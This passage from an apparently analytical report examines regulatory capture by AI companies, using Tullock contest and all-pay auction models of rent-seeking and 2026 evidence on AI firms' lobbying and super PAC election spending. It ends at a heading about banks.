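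The sample was small and not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Those employees might have hidden their firm's strategy, but some would have known it. The counts also include only what experts noticed, so they may understate channels that are effective partly because few people notice them.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture", such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down risks, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of these for their relevance to capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around international AI summits and the final EU negotiations, between October 2023 and March 2025. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common justification for resisting rules was that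 regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape at 15%.

These totals are a poor guide to how common each tactic is. They depend heavily on which articles were chosen, as lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people read each article separately. They initially identified exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and none in common in 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The list also includes breaking existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do, which may be harmful but don't necessarily change any regulation.

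Neither study can show that influence caused a particular rule, and Birhane and colleagues say so about their own. Showing this would require a comparison like Stigler's, between places where an interest group was strong and similar places where it was weak. A researcher might compare state bills that began with the same wording but drew different amounts of lobbying, or trace a change in a threshold to the firm that proposed the change. Someone would still have to judge whether the change harmed the public.

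### The dispute over motive

The best-known accusation of capture in American AI policy came in October 2025 from David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and a venture investor. Responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of what AI might become, Sacks said the company was pursuing a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering. He also blamed it for state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that California's SB 53, which the company had supported, exempted firms with annual revenue below $500 million, that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that it had long preferred a national standard.

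The exemption makes it unlikely that Anthropic supported the law to harm start-ups. But the company could have gained an advantage over large rivals, because it already published much of what the law required. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want their own practices written into law so that competitors have to follow them too.

The dispute involves at least three possible motives, which predict different behaviour.

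| Motive | Rules the firm should support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | Duties that it already meets and its rivals do not | Support for rules that bind it more tightly than its rivals |
| Heading off stricter rules | A mild law when a harsher one seems likely, preferably with pre-emption | Support for binding rules when nothing stricter was likely |
| Belief in the danger | Rules that reduce the risk, even at its own expense | Opposition to effective rules because they are costly |

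Anthropic's campaign against the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws is fairly good evidence that it believes AI should be regulated. The ban would have removed the threat of strict state rules, so a firm that mainly feared regulation should have welcomed it, and opposing it made Anthropic enemies in the White House. A firm that wanted to burden its rivals could also have opposed the ban, but only if it expected an advantage large enough to outweigh the political damage.

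The framework's threshold is harder to interpret because it closes a gap in safety but also puts duties on Anthropic's best-funded new competitors. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, provided that their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion. A well-funded laboratory with no sales would therefore be covered by the framework, but it would escape the heavier duties in the FRONTIER Act.

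The October draft fits the second motive better than the company's earlier positions did. By then California, New York and Illinois had passed laws, and the FRONTIER Act would have gone further, so a milder federal law that overrode parts of the state laws had become valuable. But someone who thinks AI is dangerous might also have offered a modest bill, expecting a divided Congress to accept nothing stronger. Anthropic's motives may also be mixed, since people who think AI is dangerous can own shares in a company that profits from the rules they support.

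OpenAI's record fits the second motive better. It proposed licensing in 2023, when Congress had no bill ready to pass, but opposed SB 1047 when a legislature was about to impose duties on it. It then sought federal pre-emption of state laws, and backed audits after several proposals had included them. A sincere preference for national rules would explain some of this, but not its lobbying in Europe, where the proposed law would have applied across the whole EU.

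Sacks's charge also leaves out how much industry lobbying opposes regulation. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a firm captures policy when it blocks a useful safety law as well as when it secures an unnecessary licensing requirement. Venture investors and Nvidia stand to gain from weaker rules, but that doesn't prove their arguments wrong, just as Anthropic's interests don't disprove its warnings.

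Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act should be a better test of Anthropic's motives. Her outline keeps federal audits but lets stricter state laws stand, so Anthropic would get a stronger national regime without the relief from state rules that the company's own draft offers. In June the company wrote that Congress should override state law only if the federal regime was rigorous. If Anthropic now opposes a rigorous bill because the bill leaves state law alone, it probably valued pre-emption more than it admitted.

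## How much firms would spend to win a rent: the contest models

How much a firm will spend to influence a rule depends on what the rule is worth to it, how many rivals are also spending, and how officials respond to the money. Economists study this with contest models, in which several firms spend money to win a rent and the losers do not get their money back. Any dollar value for a frontier licence is hypothetical, but in these models the share of the rent that firms spend competing for it depends on their relative stakes, not on its size.

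### The claim that nothing is left

In the 1950s economists began to measure the harm that monopoly does, and found surprisingly little. A monopolist's high price drives away some customers who would have paid more than the product cost to make. Economists call this lost value the **deadweight loss**, and a well-known estimate for the United States put it at less than 0.1% of national output. The extra money that the remaining customers paid did not count as a loss, because it went to the monopolist.

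Tullock objected in 1967 that firms will spend money to obtain such a gain. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock 2003) gives the example of a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to force out its competitors. The firm would spend the $99, and its accounts would show a profit of only $1. Tullock compared this spending with theft. Stolen money still exists, but society loses the time and equipment that thieves put into stealing and their victims put into stopping them.

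Krueger applied the same reasoning to import licences in 1974, assuming that competition would drive firms to spend as much as the licences were worth. The American law professor Richard Posner (1974) extended it to monopoly in general in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*. He assumed that firms keep spending until the expected profit from seeking a monopoly is zero. A deadweight loss of 0.1% of national output then implied a total loss of about 3.4%, though he distrusted the profit figures behind that calculation. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison describe this view in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* as firms spending $1 to capture $1.

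This conclusion depends on several assumptions. New firms must be free to join the contest as long as they can expect a profit. The contestants must be identical, with no advantage for an incumbent. They must also be risk-neutral, meaning they value a one-in-ten chance of $10 million as highly as a certain $1 million. Finally, their spending must have no use beyond winning the contest.

A contest for a frontier licence would fail to meet most of these conditions. Few firms can train a frontier model, and those that already do know the officials. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, pointed out that special knowledge, political connections and incumbency often limit a contest to a few participants. Economists therefore needed a model of how a few firms would behave.

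### A lottery for a licence

Tullock proposed one in 1980. In what economists now call the **Tullock contest**, lobbying is like buying lottery tickets: each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, set out the mathematics. Suppose n firms compete for a licence worth V to each of them. A firm that spends x, while its rivals spend y between them, wins with probability x/(x + y), so its expected gain is

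V × x/(x + y) − x

An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)². The firm keeps spending until that improvement is worth exactly a dollar:

V × y/(x + y)² = 1

Identical firms all spend the same amount, so y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Putting these into the equation gives x = V(n − 1)/n² for each firm. Total spending is n times as much:

V(n − 1)/n

If two firms compete for a licence worth $1 billion, each spends $250 million, and together they spend 50% of its value. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain is $250 million. Neither would gain by spending more. Raising its spending to $300 million would increase a firm's chance of winning only to 54.5% and reduce its expected gain to about $245 million. With five firms, each spends $160 million, and the total reaches 80% of the licence's value. With a hundred firms, the total would be 99%, so Posner's assumption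 is nearly right when many firms compete.

The 20% of the rent left over in the five-firm case may attract newcomers. Suppose that each firm must first spend $40 million on a Washington office and staff who understand the licensing rules. Five firms would each spend $40 million on entry and $160 million on lobbying, for a total of $1 billion. A sixth would stay out, because its expected gain after lobbying would be only $28 million, less than the $40 million cost of entry. Higgins and colleagues also found that firms spend the full value of the rent on average, in a model where they decide at random whether to pay the cost of entry. For a frontier licence, though, the real cost of entry is the cost of developing the ability to train a frontier model. Few firms would pay that just to compete for a licence, although a valuable licence might speed up firms already trying to qualify.

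Officials may respond more or less strongly to spending than a lottery does. Tullock allowed for this by raising each firm's spending to a power, r, before working out its share. If r is 2, a firm that spends twice as much as its only rival wins 80% of the time. If r is 0.5, it wins 59% of the time. The same steps as before give total spending of

r × V(n − 1)/n

The value of r would be low if officials chose mainly on the results of safety tests and gave little weight to lobbying. If r were 0.2, five firms would together spend only 16% of the licence's value trying to win it.

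The formula fails when r is greater than n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two firms and 1.25 for five. At that limit, total spending equals V. Above it, firms that spent what the formula gives would expect to lose money, and each would do better to spend nothing. But if all of them spent nothing, any one of them could win the licence with a trivial sum, so the firms can't all settle on a fixed amount. Some of Tullock's numerical examples were above the limit and showed firms spending more than the prize was worth. He recognised that rational firms would not do that on average.

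### When the highest spender wins

As r rises, officials become more likely to choose the firm that spends most. In the extreme case they always choose it, and economists call this an **all-pay auction** because every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins.

In such a contest, a firm that predictably spent $600 million to win a licence worth $1 billion would lose to a rival that spent $601 million, so each firm has to make its spending unpredictable. With two firms, each picks an amount at random between zero and $1 billion, with every amount equally likely. A firm that spends $300 million then wins 30% of the time, and that chance is worth the $300 million it spent. The same is true of any other amount in that range, so neither firm can do better than choosing at random. Each spends $500 million on average, so their combined spending averages $1 billion, the full value of the licence.

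Hillman and Samet showed that average total spending is the same for any number of identical firms from two upward. With five firms, each spends $200 million on average, compared with $500 million when there are two. If officials always reward the highest spender, two firms are therefore enough for total spending to equal the full rent on average.

Firms spend $1 billion on average, but the amount varies from contest to contest. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries found in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that, in contests of this kind, total spending exceeds the value of the prize 50% of the time with two firms and 44% of the time with very many. A single licensing fight that cost more than the licence was worth would therefore not prove that firms had behaved foolishly.

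Hillman and Samet found that firms that dislike risk spend less than the prize is worth, however many compete. Secrecy about who is competing can also reduce spending. Hillman and Long report that when extra lobbying brings diminishing returns (r is below 1), firms spend less in total if they don't know how many rivals they have than if they know they will face the average number.

### Why unequal firms leave more of the rent

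AI developers rarely have the same amount at stake. Suppose an incumbent earns a rent of $12 billion as the only licensed seller. If the government also licenses an entrant, competition leaves each firm with a rent of $2 billion. The incumbent therefore has $10 billion at stake in the licensing decision, and the entrant has $2 billion.

Call these values v1 and v2, and let E be the two firms' total spending. In a Tullock contest, each firm spends until an extra dollar is worth a dollar to it, as before. For the incumbent, this means that v1 times the entrant's spending equals E². For the entrant, v2 times the incumbent's spending equals E². The incumbent therefore spends E²/v2 and the entrant spends E²/v1. Adding these together and solving for E gives

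E = v1v2/(v1 + v2)

In the example, total spending, E, is about $1.67 billion, of which the incumbent spends $1.39 billion and the entrant $0.28 billion. The incumbent wins five times out of six. If each firm had $10 billion at stake, they would spend $5 billion in total.

In an all-pay auction the entrant would never spend more than $2 billion, so the incumbent never has to either. The incumbent picks an amount at random between zero and $2 billion, and spends $1 billion on average. The entrant gives up without spending anything 80% of the time. Otherwise it also chooses an amount between zero and $2 billion, which brings its average spending to $0.2 billion. The expected total is

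(v2/2)(1 + v2/v1)

or $1.2 billion.

| Who wins | Stakes of incumbent and entrant | Average total spending | Entrant's chance of winning | Incumbent's expected gain after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in proportion to spending | $10 billion each | $5 billion | 50% | $2.5 billion |
| Highest spender | $10 billion each | $10 billion | 50% | Nothing |
| Chance in proportion to spending | $10 billion and $2 billion | $1.67 billion | 17% | $6.94 billion |
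| Highest spender | $10 billion and $2 billion | $1.2 billion | 10% | $8 billion |

Firms spend less of the rent on competing for it when their stakes are unequal. The weaker firm's stake limits how much it will spend, and the stronger firm has no reason to spend much more than it needs to win. This effect is greater in the all-pay auction, where a small lead in spending is enough to win. Firms with equal stakes spend twice as much in total in the auction as in the lottery, but total spending is lower in the auction once the entrant's stake is below about 41% of the incumbent's.

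Firms with less to gain may not compete at all. A third laboratory with $1.5 billion at stake in the Tullock contest would stay out, because the other two are already spending $1.67 billion and its first dollar would buy a chance of winning worth only 90 cents. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used such differences in stakes to explain why few groups take part in many political contests and why they spend little compared with what they could win. If the government issues several identical licences, more firms benefit. In an all-pay auction for three licences, the three laboratories that value them most can expect a gain, according to *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions*.

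An official who wants firms to spend more can undo some of this effect. Hirata's *A model of two-stage all-pay auction and the role of commitment* considers two lobbyists who can each pay early or late. If the official favours early payments even slightly, he can collect almost as much as he would by selling the prize in an ordinary auction. In the example, he would collect about $2 billion, the most the entrant would bid, instead of $1.2 billion.

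A legal limit on lobbying can also increase total spending. Suppose each firm may spend at most $900 million in the all-pay contest, and officials choose at random if the two firms spend the same. The incumbent can no longer outbid an entrant that spends $900 million, so the entrant can match the incumbent and get an even chance of the licence, which is worth $1 billion to it. Both firms spend the full $900 million, and the total rises from $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion. The limit helps the entrant, whose chance of a licence rises from 10% to 50%.

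### Gains that a whole industry shares

So far each firm has lobbied for itself. But every qualifying developer would gain from pre-emption of state AI laws or a wider chip tax credit, so each would prefer the others to pay for the campaign.

Suppose five laboratories would each gain $1 billion from a federal law, and a well-organised opponent would lose $1 billion. If the laboratories acted as a single firm with $5 billion at stake, the Tullock contest implies that they would spend $694 million and win 83% of the time. If each considered only its own $1 billion, the five would spend $250 million in total and win half the time. Hillman and Long show that adding more laboratories of the same kind would not change this total. If one laboratory had more at stake than the others, it would pay for the whole campaign and the rest would pay nothing.

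This result assumes that a firm's hundredth meeting with legislators costs it no more than its first. If lobbying instead gets more expensive as a firm does more of it, all the firms contribute and a larger group can spend more in total, contrary to Olson's view that large groups are less effective. A trade association can also reduce free-riding if it can punish members who don't pay. Free-riding is therefore likely to reduce spending to win industry-wide benefits more than spending to win a licence for one firm, but how much depends on how well the industry is organised.

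### Opponents, renewals and rents that grow

The people who would pay for a rent also have a reason to lobby. Tullock (1971), in *The Cost of Transfers*, argued that people will invest in preventing transfers away from themselves as well as in obtaining transfers from others. Suppose one firm seeks a monopoly worth $1 billion that would cost customers $1.2 billion, of which $0.2 billion is deadweight loss. With no opponents or rivals, the firm could win with almost no spending. If the customers could organise as a single group, they and the firm would together spend $545 million in a Tullock contest, and the customers would block the monopoly 55% of the time. They would prevent $109 million of deadweight loss on average, much less than the two sides would spend. The customers would still be right to fight, because they also stand to lose the $1 billion that would go to the firm.

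Total spending can exceed the rent when the rent comes from the losing firm. Suppose a rule would transfer $1 billion of business from one laboratory to another, and the loser would be $1.2 billion worse off because it could not put some of its staff and equipment to other uses. The difference between winning and losing is then $2.2 billion for each laboratory. In a Tullock contest each spends $550 million, and the $1.1 billion total is more than the winner gains. Both laboratories would be better off on average without the contest, but neither can safely ignore it, because a laboratory that spent nothing would lose $1.2 billion.

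Firms also have to defend many rents after winning them. A permanent licence that earns $1 billion a year is worth $10 billion today if investors require a 10% annual return. Two equal firms in a Tullock contest would together spend $5 billion on it. If officials instead award the licence afresh every year, the prize is only one year's rent, and the firms together spend $500 million a year. Over time, the annual contests use up the same half of the rent, but spending in any one year is only 5% of the value of a permanent licence. A low figure for one year's lobbying is therefore weak evidence that firms will keep most of the rent.

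A licence that the government might abolish is also worth less from the start, so firms would spend less to obtain it. A 10% chance of abolition each year would reduce the value of the licence in the example by about half.

Lobbying can also increase the rent itself. Suppose two developers are competing for a $1 billion compute grant, and every dollar either spends on lobbying persuades legislators to add 50 cents to it. This lowers the net cost of lobbying, because the winner gets back part of what both have spent. Their total spending rises from $500 million, the amount they would spend if the grant were fixed, to $1 billion, and the grant grows to $1.5 billion. Each developer spends $500 million for an even chance of winning, so it expects to gain $250 million, the same as with a fixed grant. Taxpayers pay an extra $500 million, and the developers spend an extra $500 million on lobbying.

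### What firms spend and what society loses

Contest models predict how much firms will spend, but society loses only the part of that spending that uses up something of value. If a developer pays a lawyer $1 million to lobby for a permit, society loses the other work she would have done. If that work would have been worth $300,000, the remaining $700,000 is a transfer to her. A payment to the treasury, such as a share of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China, is also a transfer. If the two unequal firms in the Tullock contest competed only by paying money to the treasury, they would still spend $1.67 billion, but the treasury would receive all of it.

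Payments to officials are a harder case. Krueger recognised that bribes could pass the rent from an import licence to the officials who issue it. The bribes are a transfer at first, but they make the officials' jobs more valuable, so people may spend time and money competing for those jobs. Hillman and Long describe bureaucracies in which junior officials pass part of their bribes to their superiors, so there can be a contest at every level. Campaign donations are also partly a transfer, although candidates use up much of the money advertising against each other.

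Some of the spending may do good. A developer that commissions a thorough safety test to impress a licensing agency might learn of a danger it can fix. *Social costs of monopoly and regulation*, a case study of domestic airlines, found that treating all such spending as waste can seriously overstate the loss, for example when a regulated monopoly uses its rent to attract customers from unregulated competitors.

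Lobbying is therefore most likely to dissipate a rent when the money buys nothing else of value and either many similar firms can compete or a few similar firms face officials who always favour the highest spender. If one strong incumbent and a few weak entrants competed for a frontier licence, much of the rent would probably remain.

Low spending would not make the rent harmless. In the example of the incumbent and the entrant, licensing both firms reduces their combined rent from $12 billion to $4 billion, and customers gain at least the $8 billion difference through lower prices. The incumbent usually keeps the entrant from getting a licence, and spends less than $1.4 billion to do so. Spending is low because the entrant has little to gain from a licence, even though customers lose a great deal when it is kept out.

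Officials may also hide a rent by providing it in a wasteful way. Hillman and Long recount Tullock's example of bus drivers who work on nearly empty routes. Paying them to stay at home would be cheaper, but voters would object. An AI developer might similarly find it easier to obtain a favourable licensing rule than a direct payment from the treasury, even if the rule costs the public more. If a developer persuades officials to drop a safety test that works, the public bears the extra risk however little the developer spent on lobbying.

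## How much firms do spend: the evidence on dissipation

Companies usually spend far less on politics than the favours at stake would seem to justify. A company seeking a $1 billion tax break might spend $1 million on lobbyists and donations, or 0.1% of the prize, whereas two equal firms in Tullock's lottery model would together spend half of it. Tullock pointed out this gap in 1972, and economists now call it the **Tullock puzzle**. The models may be wrong, the records may leave out most of the spending, or favours may be harder to buy than they look. No government collects statistics on rent-seeking, so researchers have had to study it indirectly.

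### Import licences in India and Turkey

Krueger's 1974 article estimated the value of rents but did not measure what firms spent to get them. For India in 1964, she added up the rents from import licences, price-controlled goods, rationed credit, scarce railway space and public investment. She took import licences to be worth 75% of the value of the goods, which she considered cautious because an official inquiry had put the licences' market value at one to five times their face value. The total came to 7.3% of national income, with import restrictions alone accounting for 5.1%, according to Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*. For Turkey in 1968, she compared the landed cost of a sample of imports with their wholesale prices, and put the rents from import licences at 15% of national output.

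Writers often quote these percentages as the cost of rent-seeking. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) points out that they are an upper bound, since firms may have spent much less than the licences were worth. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, covered more kinds of control, counted the whole value of the rents as a cost, and put it at 30% to 45% of India's output in 1980–81. If firms had spent only a tenth of the value of those rents seeking them, the same data would give 3% to 4.5%.

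### Lotteries for cellular licences

In the 1980s the US Federal Communications Commission awarded most of its cellular telephone licences outside the largest cities by lottery. Almost anyone could enter, and applicants could not improve their odds through connections with officials. Winners could resell their licences, so researchers could see what the licences were worth. Posner had expected full dissipation under roughly these conditions, so the lottery was close to an experimental test of his prediction. The commission received nearly 400,000 applications, many from members of the public who had paid a company to fill in the forms.

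Thomas Hazlett and Robert Michaels compared the cost of applying with the value of the licences in *The Cost of Rent-Seeking* (1993), and found that dissipation was often far from complete. A rough calculation shows how that could happen. About 700 markets went to lottery, and each drew some 570 applications on average. If an application cost $1,000 (an illustrative figure), applicants spent about $570,000 on an average market. One group of winners sold its licence for Cape Cod, Massachusetts, for $41 million. That licence was unusually valuable, but even 5,000 applications at $1,000 each would have cost only about an eighth of the sale price. Many people who could have entered probably did not know what a licence would fetch.

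The study covers only spending on applications. The commission reserved one of the two licences in each market for local telephone companies, and the study omits any lobbying that helped them keep that privilege.

### Campaign money and lobbying

Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder examined this puzzle in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Defence firms gave about $10.6 million to candidates and parties around the 2000 election, when the government was buying some $134 billion of defence goods a year. They also reviewed about 40 studies of how donations affect votes in Congress. In three cases out of four, the studies found no significant effect or an effect in the opposite of the expected direction. They concluded that most donors give small sums because they enjoy taking part in politics, not as an investment.

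The defence comparison exaggerates the puzzle, because most of the $134 billion paid for steel, engineers and other real costs. If 2% of it was rent, the donations were still only 0.4% of that rent. Votes are also a poor measure of influence, because a donor may care more about one clause that a committee rewrites, or about a bill that never reaches a vote. Companies spend several times as much on lobbying as on donations.

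In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang studied energy companies' lobbying on federal energy legislation during the 2007–08 Congress. Kang fitted a contest model in which firms with different stakes choose how much to spend for or against each policy. Lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, yet its average return was over 130%. A small effect can produce a return that high when the policy is valuable enough. If a $1 million campaign raises the chance of a policy worth $1 billion to a firm by 0.23 percentage points, the firm expects to gain $2.3 million, a return of 130%.

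That return is an average, and firms' last dollar may only have broken even, so it does not mean they should have spent more. The estimate also relies on the assumption that firms choose their spending as described in the contest model, and it covers only disclosed spending in one industry during one Congress.

### What AI companies report

American companies that employ lobbyists must report their spending to Congress every quarter. These are the federal totals for 2026, in millions of dollars.

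| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |

The laboratories' first-quarter figures come from Fortune (2026), and their third-quarter figures come from Infobae. The second-quarter figures for all three companies come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Meta's other figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Nvidia reported spending $1.25 million in the second quarter and $2.15 million in the third. Anthropic's spending has grown fastest, from only $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025.

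*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Washington watchdog POGO, puts the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million, but their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. That makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the others, but it doesn't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the companies' filings.

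Double counting is a likelier explanation. A company's report includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees as income, so adding both sets of reports counts the fees twice. POGO found a 23% rise from the second quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for that quarter, against $4.42 million in the filings. The gap is therefore about $1.7 million in both quarters, which fits double counting if the companies paid outside firms a steady retainer. Infobae also gives Nvidia $6 million for 2025, while *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives $4.9 million. Double counting is inferred only from the size of these gaps. Still, $5.8 million is the better figure, and The Verge reached nearly the same total from the filings, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

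Either total is tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at around $70 billion in late September, though an August report had put it just above $40 billion.

| Company and period | Lobbying | Revenue over a similar period | Lobbying as a share | Status of the revenue figure |
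|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter 2026 | $2.11 million | About $16 billion | 0.013% | Unaudited press report |
| OpenAI, third quarter 2026 | $1.53 million | About $17.5 billion | 0.009% | Unaudited press report |
| Nvidia, third quarter 2026 | $2.15 million | $96.2 billion (quarter to 26 July) | 0.002% | Published by the company, unaudited |
| Meta, 2025 | $26.29 million | About $201 billion | 0.013% | Audited |

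Anthropic spent $130 on lobbying for every $1 million of its sales. Meta spent the same proportion in 2025, though its total was the largest of any company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

Spending totals don't show what a company got for its money or which rule it wanted. A company's filing lists the bills its lobbyists discussed, but the company may have supported a bill, opposed it or wanted to change one clause, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) also cautions. The totals also cover much besides the training of frontier models. For example, Nvidia's lobbyists discussed 6G networks and quantum computing.

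Laboratories and chip makers account for only part of AI lobbying. Lobbyists reported representing 774 organisations on AI in 2025, according to an OpenSecrets analysis in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Oprysko (2026) reported in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* that lobbying revenue from AI work exceeded $53 million in the first quarter of 2026. Many of those clients are hospitals, insurers and arms manufacturers with no interest in who may train a frontier model.

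### The midterm elections

The developers and investors spent more on elections than on lobbying. Most of the election money went through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, supports light federal rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The other, Public First, is heavily backed by Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards.

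Published totals differ because they cover different spending. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First by that group's own count, or more than $117 million together. The larger sum probably includes overheads and spending on state races, such as the $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

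The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026) analysed federal election records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, which The Intercept published on 29 October, and counted a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. That was 42% of the $50.7 million the two networks had spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

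After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election. In the final weeks, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Forty-one of its 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of its candidates were running in safe seats.

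### How large the rent would have to be

When a rent is ten times the spending, the spending dissipates a tenth of it. The table below spreads the networks' $117 million over the two-year election cycle and scales one quarter's lobbying spending up to a full year.

| Spending counted | Amount per year | Annual rent of which it is a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | $23 million | $230 million |
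| The same, plus both election networks | $82 million | $820 million |
| All AI-related federal lobbying, plus both election networks | $270 million | $2.7 billion |

Rents of this size would be small for the industry. If OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $135 billion a year, a rule that let them charge 0.6% more without losing customers would bring in about $820 million a year. The tax credit that OpenAI requested in 2025 would have been worth $3.5 billion on a single $10 billion data centre. Nobody knows what the disputed rules are worth, but if they were worth $10 billion a year, the companies and networks in the second row would be dissipating 0.8% of that. Some of their spending pays for useful advice or comes from people who believe in their cause, so rent-seeking would use up an even smaller share.

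### Why so little

Doubtful returns explain part of the gap. If an extra $1 million hardly changes the chance of winning, as Kang found, a firm will stop spending early even when the prize is large. The midterms gave donors more reason for doubt. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. After Bores's defeat, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quoted a critic who took Leading the Future's silence as a sign that it knew it had not caused the result. Silence is weak evidence, but the losing side in that race spent almost twice as much as the winning side, which gives donors another reason to doubt that spending works. Still, firms keep raising their lobbying budgets, which they would not do if they thought lobbying was useless.

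A firm that only wants to stop a bill may not need to spend much. A bill must pass both houses of Congress and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. NDTV Profit makes this point about Leading the Future, whose spokesman mentioned the 60 votes. But the same rule makes federal pre-emption harder to win, so it cannot explain low spending by firms that want a new law.

*Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition* (1990) showed that free-riding can keep total spending on a shared rent below the average stake of a single contender. That fits the campaign for pre-emption, where a handful of wealthy donors have provided much of the money. But free-riding does not explain why Nvidia spent so little on its campaign to sell chips to China, since Nvidia stood to make most of the sales and had little reason to leave the lobbying to others. Its lobbying spending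 rose sevenfold in 2025, but only to $4.9 million, about 0.2% of the $2.4 billion of licensed chips it later sold to China in one quarter.

Public hostility explains the elections better. Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, according to an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", which made the industry's support a liability. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected to the campaign against Bores. But the networks had another reason to prefer primaries. Leading the Future thought its money did more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The laboratories increased their lobbying in every quarter of 2026, even as the public mood worsened. Hostility may have pushed some money from television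 advertisements into private meetings.

Companies can also gain influence without spending much. Legislators can't easily get technical advice elsewhere, and developers already pay engineers who can provide it. A developer that already planned to build a data centre can promote the jobs at no extra cost. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 mentioned agenda-setting far more often than donations, as one would expect if expertise mattered more than money. This is probably a large part of the answer, but it is hard to test because such influence leaves few records. Promises of jobs may also be becoming less persuasive, since voters rejected data centres in 40 of the 41 ballot measures Stan reports.

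Undisclosed spending must make the gap look wider than it is. Citation Needed notes that Leading the Future has an affiliated nonprofit that need not name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) recounts the Intercept's analysis, which found that the network also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The Intercept worked from election filings, so that money is presumably in the totals already and only its destination is hidden. Gifts to nonprofits are harder to count. Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's half is about seven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Sledge reports that Anthropic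 barred the use of its gifts on elections, so some of the money may have paid for advocacy that appears in neither the election totals nor the company's lobbying reports. Even so, for the companies and networks to dissipate a tenth of a $10 billion rent, they would have to be hiding about $920 million a year, or eleven times what they disclose.

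## Whether a valuable licence makes its holder more careful

If firms spend only a small part of a rent on winning it, they keep most of it, which could make them more careful. A laboratory whose licence brings in $2 billion a year above its costs would lose much more than one that only covers its costs if officials revoked the licence for breaking safety rules. A government that licensed so many firms that none of them earned a rent would lower prices but also weaken the penalty for carelessness. Customers pay for the rent, so the case for leaving it in place depends on how much extra care it produces.

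### The evidence from banks

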